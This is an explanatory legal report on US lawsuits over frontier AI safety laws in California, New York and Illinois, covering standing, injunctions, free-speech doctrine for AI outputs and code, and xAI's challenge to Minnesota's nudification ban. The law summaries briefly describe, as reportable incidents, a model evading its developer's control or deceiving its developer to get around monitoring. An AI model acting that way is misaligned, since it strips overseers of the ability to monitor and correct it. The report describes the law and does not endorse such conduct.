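# Court challenges to frontier AI safety laws in the United States

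## The rules at issue and how a court challenge works

A frontier AI safety law requires companies training the most compute-intensive general AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the government. The three US states with such laws are California, New York and Illinois. State laws must comply with the US Constitution, and valid federal law can override them, so a company can ask a federal court to block such a law without first breaking it and waiting for a penalty. The court may strike the law down, narrow it or leave it in place. The most important ruling often comes early, when a judge decides whether the state may enforce the law while the case goes on.

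### What the three laws require

California enacted the first of these laws, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. It took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 and, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois became the third state to enact such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) on July 6, 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues reported in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

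The three laws share much of their wording, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state model taking shape. California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

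All three laws also define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

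A large frontier developer must write and publish a safety framework, a document that explains how it assesses and limits those risks. The statutes list ten topics for the framework, including the capability thresholds at which a model could become dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and the risks of using a model inside the company before anyone outside has access to it. The legislatures let the developer choose the thresholds and safeguards, but a developer that fails to comply with its own framework violates the law.

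Frontier developers must also issue a transparency report with each release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every developer must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material. All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

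Developers send other information to the state, where it stays confidential. Large developers send a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, by default every three months. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident". One example is a loss of control over a model that results in injury. Another is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

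The statutes differ mainly in deadlines, registration, auditing and penalties. The New York column below follows the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois column follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
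| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | Within 72 hours of having facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
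| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years, plus a share of oversight costs | Every year, plus a share of oversight costs |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

The largest addition is the audit requirement. From 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent third party each year to check its compliance with the Act's framework and transparency section. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted materials. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Illinois sets no later start date for transparency reports, so on a plain reading they are required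 from January 2027. The risk summaries in those reports are based on the framework, which doesn't become mandatory until a year later.

To register in New York or Illinois, a large frontier developer files a disclosure statement that gives its identity, owners and contacts. Without a current statement, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. This requirement is the closest any of the three laws comes to a licence, though neither state's law expressly lets officials reject a developer on safety grounds. New York's office may also write rules and consider further reporting duties.

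The statutes work mostly by making companies publish and report information, so free speech is the most obvious ground for challenging them. None of them sets a maximum level of risk or requires a company to get the state's approval before releasing a model.

As of early December 2026, no lawsuit against any of the three laws was publicly known. One likely reason is that two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the Illinois bill before it passed, as Zimmermann reported in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026). Large developers were also publishing safety frameworks before any law required it, as California's legislature noted in SB 53. And two of the laws have yet to take effect. For now, the threat to the laws is indirect. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad First Amendment ruling in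 a pending case about a different California statute could undermine the transparency duties in all three.

### Who can sue, and whom

That pending case began the way such suits usually do. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* describes a complaint that names Attorney General Rob Bonta in his official capacity and asks the court to declare the law unconstitutional and block its enforcement.

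Companies name an official as the defendant because states are generally immune from private suits in federal court. Under *Ex parte Young*, a 1908 Supreme Court decision, a plaintiff can avoid that immunity by suing the officer who would enforce an unconstitutional law. For the frontier statutes, that officer is the attorney general, who alone can sue for the million-dollar penalties. A challenge to registration in New York or Illinois would probably also name the head of the agency that collects the daily fines.

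The plaintiff must then show standing, which requires a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant causes and a court order would relieve. The Supreme Court explained in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014) that a plaintiff suing before enforcement meets the injury requirement if it intends to do something that the Constitution arguably protects and the statute arguably forbids, and it faces a credible threat of enforcement.

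A large frontier developer that wanted to release a model without publishing its risk summaries should meet this requirement fairly easily, especially in New York. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reported that Attorney General Letitia James has set up a dedicated enforcement team. The state's registration portal opened on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A frontier developer with revenue under $500 million would have a weaker claim because, although it has to publish transparency reports and report incidents, the main penalty clauses in all three statutes apply only to large developers. A judge might also find a suit over the Illinois audit premature in 2026, unless the plaintiff could show that it was already spending money to prepare.

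A trade association can sue on behalf of its members if it shows that at least one member would have standing, that the suit fits the association's purpose, and that members do not need to take part individually. This allows a company to avoid challenging a safety law in its own name. Suing through an association can also broaden the relief. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts generally may not issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs before them need. An order won by one developer may therefore protect only that developer, while an association can seek protection for all its members.

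The US Justice Department is the third possible challenger, and it can act in several ways. It can sue a state itself, most naturally by arguing preemption, the displacement of state law by valid federal law. It can also join someone else's case, as it did on April 24, 2026, when it intervened in xAI's suit against Colorado's attorney general over a law on algorithmic discrimination. xAI had raised six constitutional claims, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) noted at the time that success could prevent or delay the statute, which was due to take effect on June 30. The department's least involved option is to file in support of the plaintiff, as it did that August in xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law, according to Constantin's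 *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026).

### The preliminary injunction and the appeal

A lawsuit can take years to reach a final judgment. A company that has to publish a document in the meantime cannot take it back if it later wins, so plaintiffs usually ask at once for a preliminary injunction. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) the Supreme Court required the party asking for one to show four things:

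1. It is likely to succeed on the merits, meaning on the legal claim itself.
2. It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction.
3. The balance of equities, a comparison of the hardship to each side, tips in its favor.
4. An injunction is in the public interest.

When the opponent is a government, courts treat the last two factors as one because the government's interest is the public's. In free speech cases, a judge who thinks the claim will probably succeed, which is the first factor, will usually find the other factors met and grant the injunction. The Supreme Court has long regarded even a brief loss of First Amendment freedoms as irreparable harm, and a state has little legitimate interest in enforcing an unconstitutional rule.

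xAI did not get that far in California. It filed its motion on January 16, 2026, by the account in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), and District Judge Jesus Bernal denied it on March 4. A denial at this stage settles less than it may seem to. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, point out that Bernal still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win its First Amendment claim as the case developed.

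The losing side can appeal an injunction ruling without waiting for the case to end, and can ask the appeals court for temporary relief while the appeal is pending. That relief can quickly reverse a ruling's effect, as happened in xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law that lets the state fine technology companies that enable users to create nude images of real people. On September 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to put the law on hold, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported. The judge found "without hesitation" that the balance of equities favored the state, which has an interest in protecting the public from such images, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. Four weeks later, the appeals court temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota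 law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). A state defending a frontier safety law might find the equities harder to argue than Minnesota did, because the catastrophe it wants to prevent has not happened.

Federal appeals from California go to the Ninth Circuit, from New York to the Second, and from Illinois to the Seventh, and no circuit's rulings bind another. Nearly identical duties could therefore be enforceable in New York and blocked in California until the Supreme Court resolved the conflict.

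### Facial and as-applied challenges

A plaintiff also has to choose how much of the law to attack. In a facial challenge, it argues that the law is invalid in all or most of its applications. In an as-applied challenge, it argues only that the state may not enforce the law against this company in these circumstances. For example, a developer bringing a facial challenge could claim that no state may ever require a company to publish a safety framework. In an as-applied challenge, it could accept that general duty but object to publishing a summary of a particular biological weapons test because even the redacted version would reveal too much.

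A facial win effectively removes the rule, but it is harder to get. Outside free speech law, the challenger traditionally must show that no set of circumstances exists in which the statute would be valid. Free speech plaintiffs have an easier test, under which the unconstitutional applications must be substantial relative to the legitimate ones. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws on social media moderation, the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had examined only the main applications, not the full range. A court hearing a facial challenge to SB 53 would likewise need to consider the rules on release dates and supported languages along with the contested rules on risk assessments. It could also strike one provision and keep the rest, which the severability clauses in all three statutes allow.

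### Levels of scrutiny

How likely a challenger is to succeed depends heavily on how demanding a test the court applies. Constitutional law has three main levels.

Rational basis review is the easiest standard for a state to meet. The law needs only a reasonable link to a legitimate interest, and the challenger has to rule out every plausible justification. A large developer might argue that SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold treats it worse than a smaller rival with an equally capable model. Unless the developer also claimed a violation of a fundamental right, the court would ask only whether the legislature could have had a sensible reason for the threshold. SB 53's findings include one, the burden on smaller companies.

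Under intermediate scrutiny, the state must justify the law by showing an important or substantial interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the law. Courts often use this test for commercial speech, which is speech tied to a commercial transaction. Bernal applied a version of it to AB 2013, asking whether the required training data summaries went further than California's purpose needed.

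Courts usually apply strict scrutiny when a government dictates the content of noncommercial speech. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and few laws survive. A statute that made AI developers publish a statement endorsing the state's view of political bias in chatbots would face strict scrutiny and almost certainly fail.

Courts apply a more lenient test, Zauderer review, to some laws that require companies to disclose facts about their products, and much of the argument over transparency laws is about when that test applies. Courts can also apply different levels of review to different parts of one statute. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which compels speech, and to follow it, which looks more like ordinary regulation of conduct. A court could apply heightened scrutiny to the first duty and rational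 basis review to the second.

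## Whether the outputs of AI models are protected speech

A company that objects to a rule about what its models may generate will want a court to apply strict scrutiny. To get that, it has to establish four things:

1. The text, images and other outputs of a generative model are speech.
2. Someone with constitutional rights, whether the developer, the user or a reader, has a right to produce or receive them.
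3. The rule restricts the outputs because of their content.
4. The outputs fall outside the narrow categories that the First Amendment leaves unprotected, such as incitement, obscenity and child pornography.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether a language model's answers are speech, or whose speech they would be.

None of the three frontier laws bans a particular output, but they come closest when they require a large developer to follow its own safety framework. If a framework promises that the company's models will refuse to help anyone design a pathogen, and a model helps anyway, the attorney general could seek a penalty. The company could answer that the state is punishing it for speech. *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) would help the state. In that case, the Supreme Court let a source sue two newspapers that had printed his name after promising him confidentiality, because the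 law of promises applies to everyone and the papers had chosen their own obligation. The analogy is imperfect because no statute had forced the newspapers to promise anything. A state could not use this argument to defend a law in which the legislature itself listed the forbidden outputs.

### Whose speech it could be

*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) makes the best-known case for protection. It relies on the speech rights that the developer has as a corporation, not on any rights of the program. A developer chooses what to train on and uses human feedback to encourage some answers and discourage others, much as a newspaper's owner shapes its reporting by hiring journalists and setting procedures. But the paper concedes that this argument may be too broad, because companies do many things that affect what they publish, and the First Amendment presumably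 doesn't cover every one of them. Models also generate text that nobody at the company wrote, saw or could have predicted.

Volokh and colleagues base their argument mainly on the rights of people who use the models. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda mailed to them from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights and did not need to decide whether a foreign government had any. On this view, a state that stopped chatbots from criticizing the government or discussing abortion would harm readers in the same way, regardless of who or what wrote the words. Users also write with these tools. Several federal appeals courts have held that people may record the police in public because a recording helps them speak later, and Volokh and colleagues would apply the same reasoning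 to the use of AI models.

Lawrence Lessig argues in *The First Amendment Does Not Protect Replicants* (2022) that an output isn't the speech of the people who built the system if no individual programmed its substance in advance. He adds that an output isn't protected just because people want to hear it, citing *Bluman v. FEC*, in which the courts upheld a ban on election spending by certain noncitizens even though many Americans might have wanted to hear from them. Volokh and colleagues answer that *Bluman* depends on special rules about foreigners taking part in elections. Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik argue in *AI Outputs and the First Amendment* (2023) that the right to listen should cover only communications that humans generate. The counterargument is that a communication can be just as valuable to the listener when its source has no rights.

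In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Peter Salib argues against protection with AI safety laws in mind. He reasons that a video game carries a message its makers chose, but the makers of a general chatbot design it to produce almost anything, including opinions they have never considered and would reject. In his view, the developer is therefore no more the speaker than a parent is when a child talks, and the user is not the speaker either, having only asked a question. Salib accepts that listening gets some constitutional protection, but argues that courts give less protection to activities that merely facilitate speech than to speech itself.

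Salib's account of the developer is persuasive for a raw model but less so for a finished product, because some developers now write long documents about the character and values they want a model to have, and train it to match. Still, a general policy doesn't make each answer the company's message. Developers also have a practical reason not to claim every answer as their own speech, since doing so would make it harder to deny responsibility when an answer defames someone.

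The argument that AI outputs are protected for the sake of their readers is harder to rebut, at least when a person asks a chatbot about politics, medicine or history. It is weaker when people are less involved, as when an AI agent sends commands to a laboratory robot or another company's server and there may be no human reader. Even Volokh and colleagues leave room for some special rules, including disclosure requirements.

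### What courts have said so far

In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the 2024 case on Florida's and Texas's social media laws, the Supreme Court discussed the nearest equivalent to AI output, the curation of a social media feed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders other people's posts under its own standards, as an editor does. She did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online, regardless of the platform's standards.

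Justice Amy Coney Barrett went further in a concurrence. She imagined a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let it work out what that means, and asked whether any human has then made an expressive choice. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two other justices, raised a similar doubt about algorithms that make decisions their own programmers can't explain. Four justices have therefore questioned whether protection extends to decisions made by AI. Under this reasoning, a developer that trains its model to follow a detailed written policy has a stronger claim to protection than one that trains a model to give users whatever keeps them talking.

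Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, faced the question directly in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service offering conversations with AI characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She argued that the app was a defective product. The company asked Conway to dismiss the case on the ground that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words.

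In May 2025 Conway allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She found that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She let the product claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review her ruling. The ruling does not bind other judges, and it left open whether the output would count as speech on a fuller record.

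Courts can avoid deciding whether a model's output is itself protected speech when a person publishes that output. California's AB 2839 restricted the knowing and malicious distribution of deceptive, digitally altered content about candidates in the months around an election. Christopher Kohls sued after posting a video that used an AI-generated voice to parody a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement. The law allowed satire only if it carried a label, and the required lettering was so large that the label would have filled the screen on Kohls's video.

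Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. (He ruled that federal law preempted a companion law on platforms, AB 2655.) Mendez treated AB 2839 as a content-based restriction on political speech and applied strict scrutiny. He found that California had less restrictive options, such as defamation law and answering false content with more speech. Kohls was plainly a speaker, so the use of AI to make the video did not let the state avoid the First Amendment.

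The Supreme Court's decision in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) affects how a court would choose the level of scrutiny. The Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify visitors' ages, applying intermediate scrutiny because minors have no right to the material and the burden on adults was incidental. A state that required an age check before a chatbot engaged in sexual role-play could now expect the same test. The decision is much less helpful to a state that bans an output for everyone.

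*Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) favors challengers. Colorado had barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and the lower courts had treated the ban as a regulation of professional conduct, even for a counselor who only talked with her clients. The Supreme Court held that the law, as applied to her, restricted speech based on viewpoint and required more rigorous scrutiny than the lower courts had applied. A state will therefore struggle to avoid First Amendment review merely by labeling a chatbot's advice a "service" or "treatment." But Justice Kagan noted in a concurrence that a law restricting speech on a subject without taking sides would pose a harder question. Most safety rules would be of that kind. The case also involved one person talking to another, so it does not settle whether a model's output is speech.

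### xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban

*X.AI v. Ellison*, xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, is the case most likely to produce an appellate ruling on these questions. Governor Tim Walz signed the law on May 7, 2026, after only one legislator voted against it. The law bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting a user nudify an image, doing it on a user's behalf, or advertising a service that does, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *New law bans access to nudification technology*. The people depicted can sue, and the attorney general can seek up to $500,000 per violation.

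An image counts as nudified if it shows an "intimate part" of an identifiable person that the original did not show, and looks real enough for a reasonable person to believe it. The definition of an intimate part comes from Minnesota's criminal code and includes the inner thigh. The law has no exception for consent. It also imposes strict liability, so a company can owe the penalty even if it did not know about the image and had tried to prevent it.

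The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), cited an estimate that xAI's Grok generated about three million sexualized images in 11 days after the launch of a new editing feature, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children. xAI did not dispute that Minnesota may act against such images. It sued on July 27, five days before Minnesota's ban took effect, arguing that the law restricted speech based on its content and was far too broad.

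That second claim relies on the overbreadth doctrine, which makes facial challenges easier for free speech plaintiffs. xAI's lawyer told the court that Minnesota "would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves," according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* (2026). The company also pointed to satirical images of shirtless politicians and to medical and religious pictures.

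Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), a commentary on the case, compared the new law unfavorably with Minnesota's earlier law on sharing intimate images without consent. The state's supreme court upheld the earlier law under strict scrutiny in *State v. Casillas* (2020) because the legislature had required intent and lack of consent and had exempted obviously protected speech. The new law has no such requirements. In its August filing, the US Justice Department took no position on whether the judge should grant the injunction, but it noted that federal law on intimate images requires knowledge and would not cover an AI picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, while Minnesota's new law might.

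Minnesota mainly argued in response that xAI has no speech at stake. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), pointed out that xAI had described Grok's output as images and videos "that users create". The state argued that if users are the creators, the company only supplies a tool, and a legislature may regulate what a tool can do. It compared the ban to the federal prohibition on breaking digital copyright locks, which a federal appeals court upheld in 2024 as a regulation of conduct.

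Minnesota also argued that xAI could not assert its users' rights. The company forbids nudification and has sued users over it, so its interests conflict with those of people who want to make such images. This argument covers only part of the case. xAI's policy targets nude and sexualized images made without consent, and a user who wants a picture of herself in a bikini has no obvious conflict with the company. Judge Conway's ruling in *Garcia*, which Minnesota cited because it treated a chatbot app as a product, also let the chatbot company assert its users' rights.

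The state then argued that the ban is content-neutral, so intermediate scrutiny applies, and that the ban would survive strict scrutiny anyway. It said the ban excludes parody because it covers only realistic images, and that people can still use ordinary editing software or take the photograph themselves. It also argued that other laws apply only after someone has found the image and identified its maker, when the victim has already been injured.

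The state's claim that the law is content-neutral looks weak. Whether Grok may generate a picture depends on what the picture shows, and under *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) a law that draws that distinction on its face is content-based, however good its purpose. The state has a better argument under *Moody*, which requires a challenger to compare a law's valid applications with its invalid ones. Child pornography and obscenity have no constitutional protection, and the same may be true of many sexual images of real people made without their consent. By the attorney general's account, xAI supplied one declaration, one company policy and no figures on how many lawful images the ban would stop.

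Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI emergency relief on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4 without resolving any of these issues. His main reason was that xAI had waited almost three months to sue, a delay that he wrote "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm." He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to succeed on the merits, according to AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

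The Eighth Circuit, which hears appeals from Minnesota, does not presume irreparable harm just because a free speech claim looks strong. It refused to block Minnesota's election deepfake law in *Kohls v. Ellison* in February 2026. Minnesota's lawyers also cited *Maixner v. Eidsness* (2026), in which the Eighth Circuit reversed an injunction because the trial judge had presumed irreparable harm.

xAI appealed on the day of the ruling. Frank declined to suspend the law during the appeal, as Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, reported, but on October 2 the Eighth Circuit did so. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which relayed a CBS Minnesota report. The judges may have thought the overbreadth claim strong, or the delay excusable,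 or both. Nobody can cite the order as a holding that AI images are protected speech.

The appeal could matter well beyond nude images. *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) suggests that it may settle what state of mind a law must require before an AI company can be liable for an output. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books whether or not they knew the contents. The Court reasoned that booksellers would stock only what they had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books as well. xAI is in a similar position because no company can check every image before a user sees it. Minnesota would answer that a bookseller doesn't make the books, and that xAI can switch the feature off.

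The dispute over timing also matters for challenges to the frontier laws. California's law is already in force, so a developer that sought a preliminary injunction now would have to explain why it had waited. A developer that challenged New York's or Illinois's law in the last days of December would be suing at the same point in the year as xAI did.

### A ban on help with biological weapons

Nudification laws regulate images that are often unprotected, while a frontier safety law would more likely restrict dangerous knowledge. Suppose a state forbade developers to let a public model give detailed help with making or spreading a biological weapon. The output would be a written explanation that a person could learn from, so the argument from listeners' rights would apply. The law would also restrict outputs by subject. Unless a court accepted Salib's view or treated the law as a rule about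 a product's function, the state would need either an exception to First Amendment protection or a very good justification.

The First Amendment exception for incitement is a poor fit for AI outputs such as laboratory protocols. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish advocacy only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A laboratory protocol doesn't urge anyone to act, and a person might need months to carry it out.

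The exception for speech integral to criminal conduct, which the Supreme Court set out in *Giboney v. Empire Storage* (1949), is more promising. It covers soliciting a crime and helping someone commit one. But such offenses normally depend on what the speaker knows or intends. For example, a federal statute makes it a crime to teach someone how to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction only if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient plans to use it for one.

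In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court let relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that it intended to help murderers, whereas a developer that trains its model to refuse such requests is trying not to help them. This exception to First Amendment protection would apply to a company that knew a particular user was planning an attack and kept serving that user, but probably not to one whose safeguards a stranger had defeated.

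The closest precedent on dangerous teaching is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Federal law forbids giving material support, including training and expert advice, to foreign groups the government has designated as terrorist organizations. The plaintiffs wanted to teach a Kurdish militant group how to resolve disputes peacefully and petition the United Nations. The Supreme Court accepted that the law, as applied to them, restricted speech because of its content and had to meet demanding scrutiny, but upheld it. The government's case for banning lessons in weaponizing a virus therefore looks strong, since the Court let it ban lessons in peaceful negotiation because they might indirectly help terrorists.

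The law in *Holder*, however, applied only to people who knowingly worked with a designated group, and the Court stressed that they remained free to say what they liked independently of the group. A chatbot's user is usually a stranger with no known connection to terrorism. The justices also deferred to the judgment of Congress and the executive on national security and foreign affairs, and a state legislature can't count on the same deference.

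Some scholars would add a new exception to First Amendment protection. Eugene Volokh's *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005) argues that the government should be able to restrict speech that helps people commit extraordinarily serious crimes, such as nuclear or biological attacks. The Supreme Court has been reluctant to recognize new categories of unprotected speech, so a state would be wiser to prepare for strict scrutiny than to rely on a new exception.

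Preventing a deliberate epidemic is as compelling an interest as a government can have, but the state would still need evidence that models add to the danger. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court faulted California for defending its restriction on selling violent video games to minors with studies that did not show that the games caused violence. Developers' own tests of how much their models help with biological weapons would be the obvious evidence. A challenger would reply that much of the information is already in journals and textbooks. But a model, unlike a textbook, can explain to a novice why their own experiment failed.

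The rest would depend on the wording. A ban on "information about dangerous pathogens" would restrict vaccine researchers and students, and would probably fail. A ban that covered only step-by-step help with production and release, allowed access for vetted scientists, and penalized companies only for knowing or reckless failures would have a good chance of being upheld. If the state fined a developer for every harmful answer, however careful the company had been, the developer could make the strict liability argument that xAI is making in the Eighth Circuit.

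## Whether code, model weights and training are protected speech

A developer can also base a free speech claim on writing code, training a model and releasing its weights, all before the model answers anyone. Such a claim could challenge rules on security, testing and release that don't address what a model may say. The precedents come from cases about encryption, DVDs and guns.

### Source code as a way of explaining ideas

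Programmers write source code in languages that people can read. Software then turns it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Federal export rules covered encryption software, so he needed the State Department's permission to publish it. The department refused permission for both the source code and an academic paper describing the algorithm, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024).

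Bernstein sued and won in the trial court, then won again in the Ninth Circuit in May 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that the rules were a licensing system for scientific publication, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards, such as a firm deadline for a decision. She held that Snuffle's source code was expression because cryptographers use such code to state their ideas precisely and check each other's work. She expressed no opinion on object code. The dissenting judge saw encryption source code as a building tool whose ultimate purpose is to encrypt messages.

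The slogan "code is speech" comes from the case, but Fletcher's opinion has no legal force. The Ninth Circuit voted that September to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government then loosened its rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back without a new ruling, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. A judge hearing a challenge to California's frontier law could find Fletcher's reasoning persuasive but would not have to follow it.

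In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court considered what the code could do only when asking whether the government had a good enough reason to restrict it. It chose intermediate scrutiny and left the trial court to apply it to the rules, which the government had since amended.

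In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hacker magazine's publisher had posted online a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, in both source and object code, despite a federal ban on distributing tools that break digital copyright locks. The Second Circuit treated both kinds of code as speech when one programmer uses them to communicate with another. But it upheld the ban under intermediate scrutiny, because the law restricted the program only for its ability to make a computer decrypt a disc. The court also said that a programmer's commands to a computer are never protected speech. *Corley* is binding in New York, so a company challenging the RAISE Act could still lose even if it persuaded a judge that its code is speech.

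### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol. In 2013 the State Department told it to take them down. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to block that demand during the lawsuit, without deciding whether the files were speech. The judges reasoned that if the company could post its files during the lawsuit, they would stay online forever, even if the government later won. A court could apply the same reasoning to the release of a model's weights.

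The federal government settled with Defense Distributed in 2018, but the dispute moved to the states, as the Richmond Journal of Law and Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts. New Jersey's attorney general ordered the company to stop publishing its gun files for the state's residents. The legislature then made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey except a licensed gun manufacturer a digital file that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed sued and lost in the Third Circuit on February 12, 2026.

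Judge Cheryl Krause, writing for a unanimous panel in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), agreed that the First Amendment can cover code. But she held that it doesn't cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use, and that the person claiming protection must show which kind is at issue. She told courts to consider:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source or object code
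- how people use it
- who is communicating through it, and with whom
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both
- what it communicates, if anything

Krause rejected the comparison with musical scores because playing or composing music is always expressive, while code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. She preferred to compare code with aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products, like a compass, even though they convey information.

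Krause did not decide whether gun files are speech. The company's complaint listed file formats and asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but it did not explain what the files contained or how people used them. The company had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add details. An AI developer in the same court would have to explain who studies its code or weights and what they learn.

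The company has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Its lawyers, Blackman and Flores, argue in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that Krause considered the code's function too early. They point out that courts first treat threats and incitement as speech, despite their practical effects, and then ask whether the government may punish them. The order matters because *Junger* requires the government to justify a restriction on source code, whereas a plaintiff can lose under Krause's test before the government has justified anything. According to the petition, a federal judge in Florida adopted her test two weeks later.

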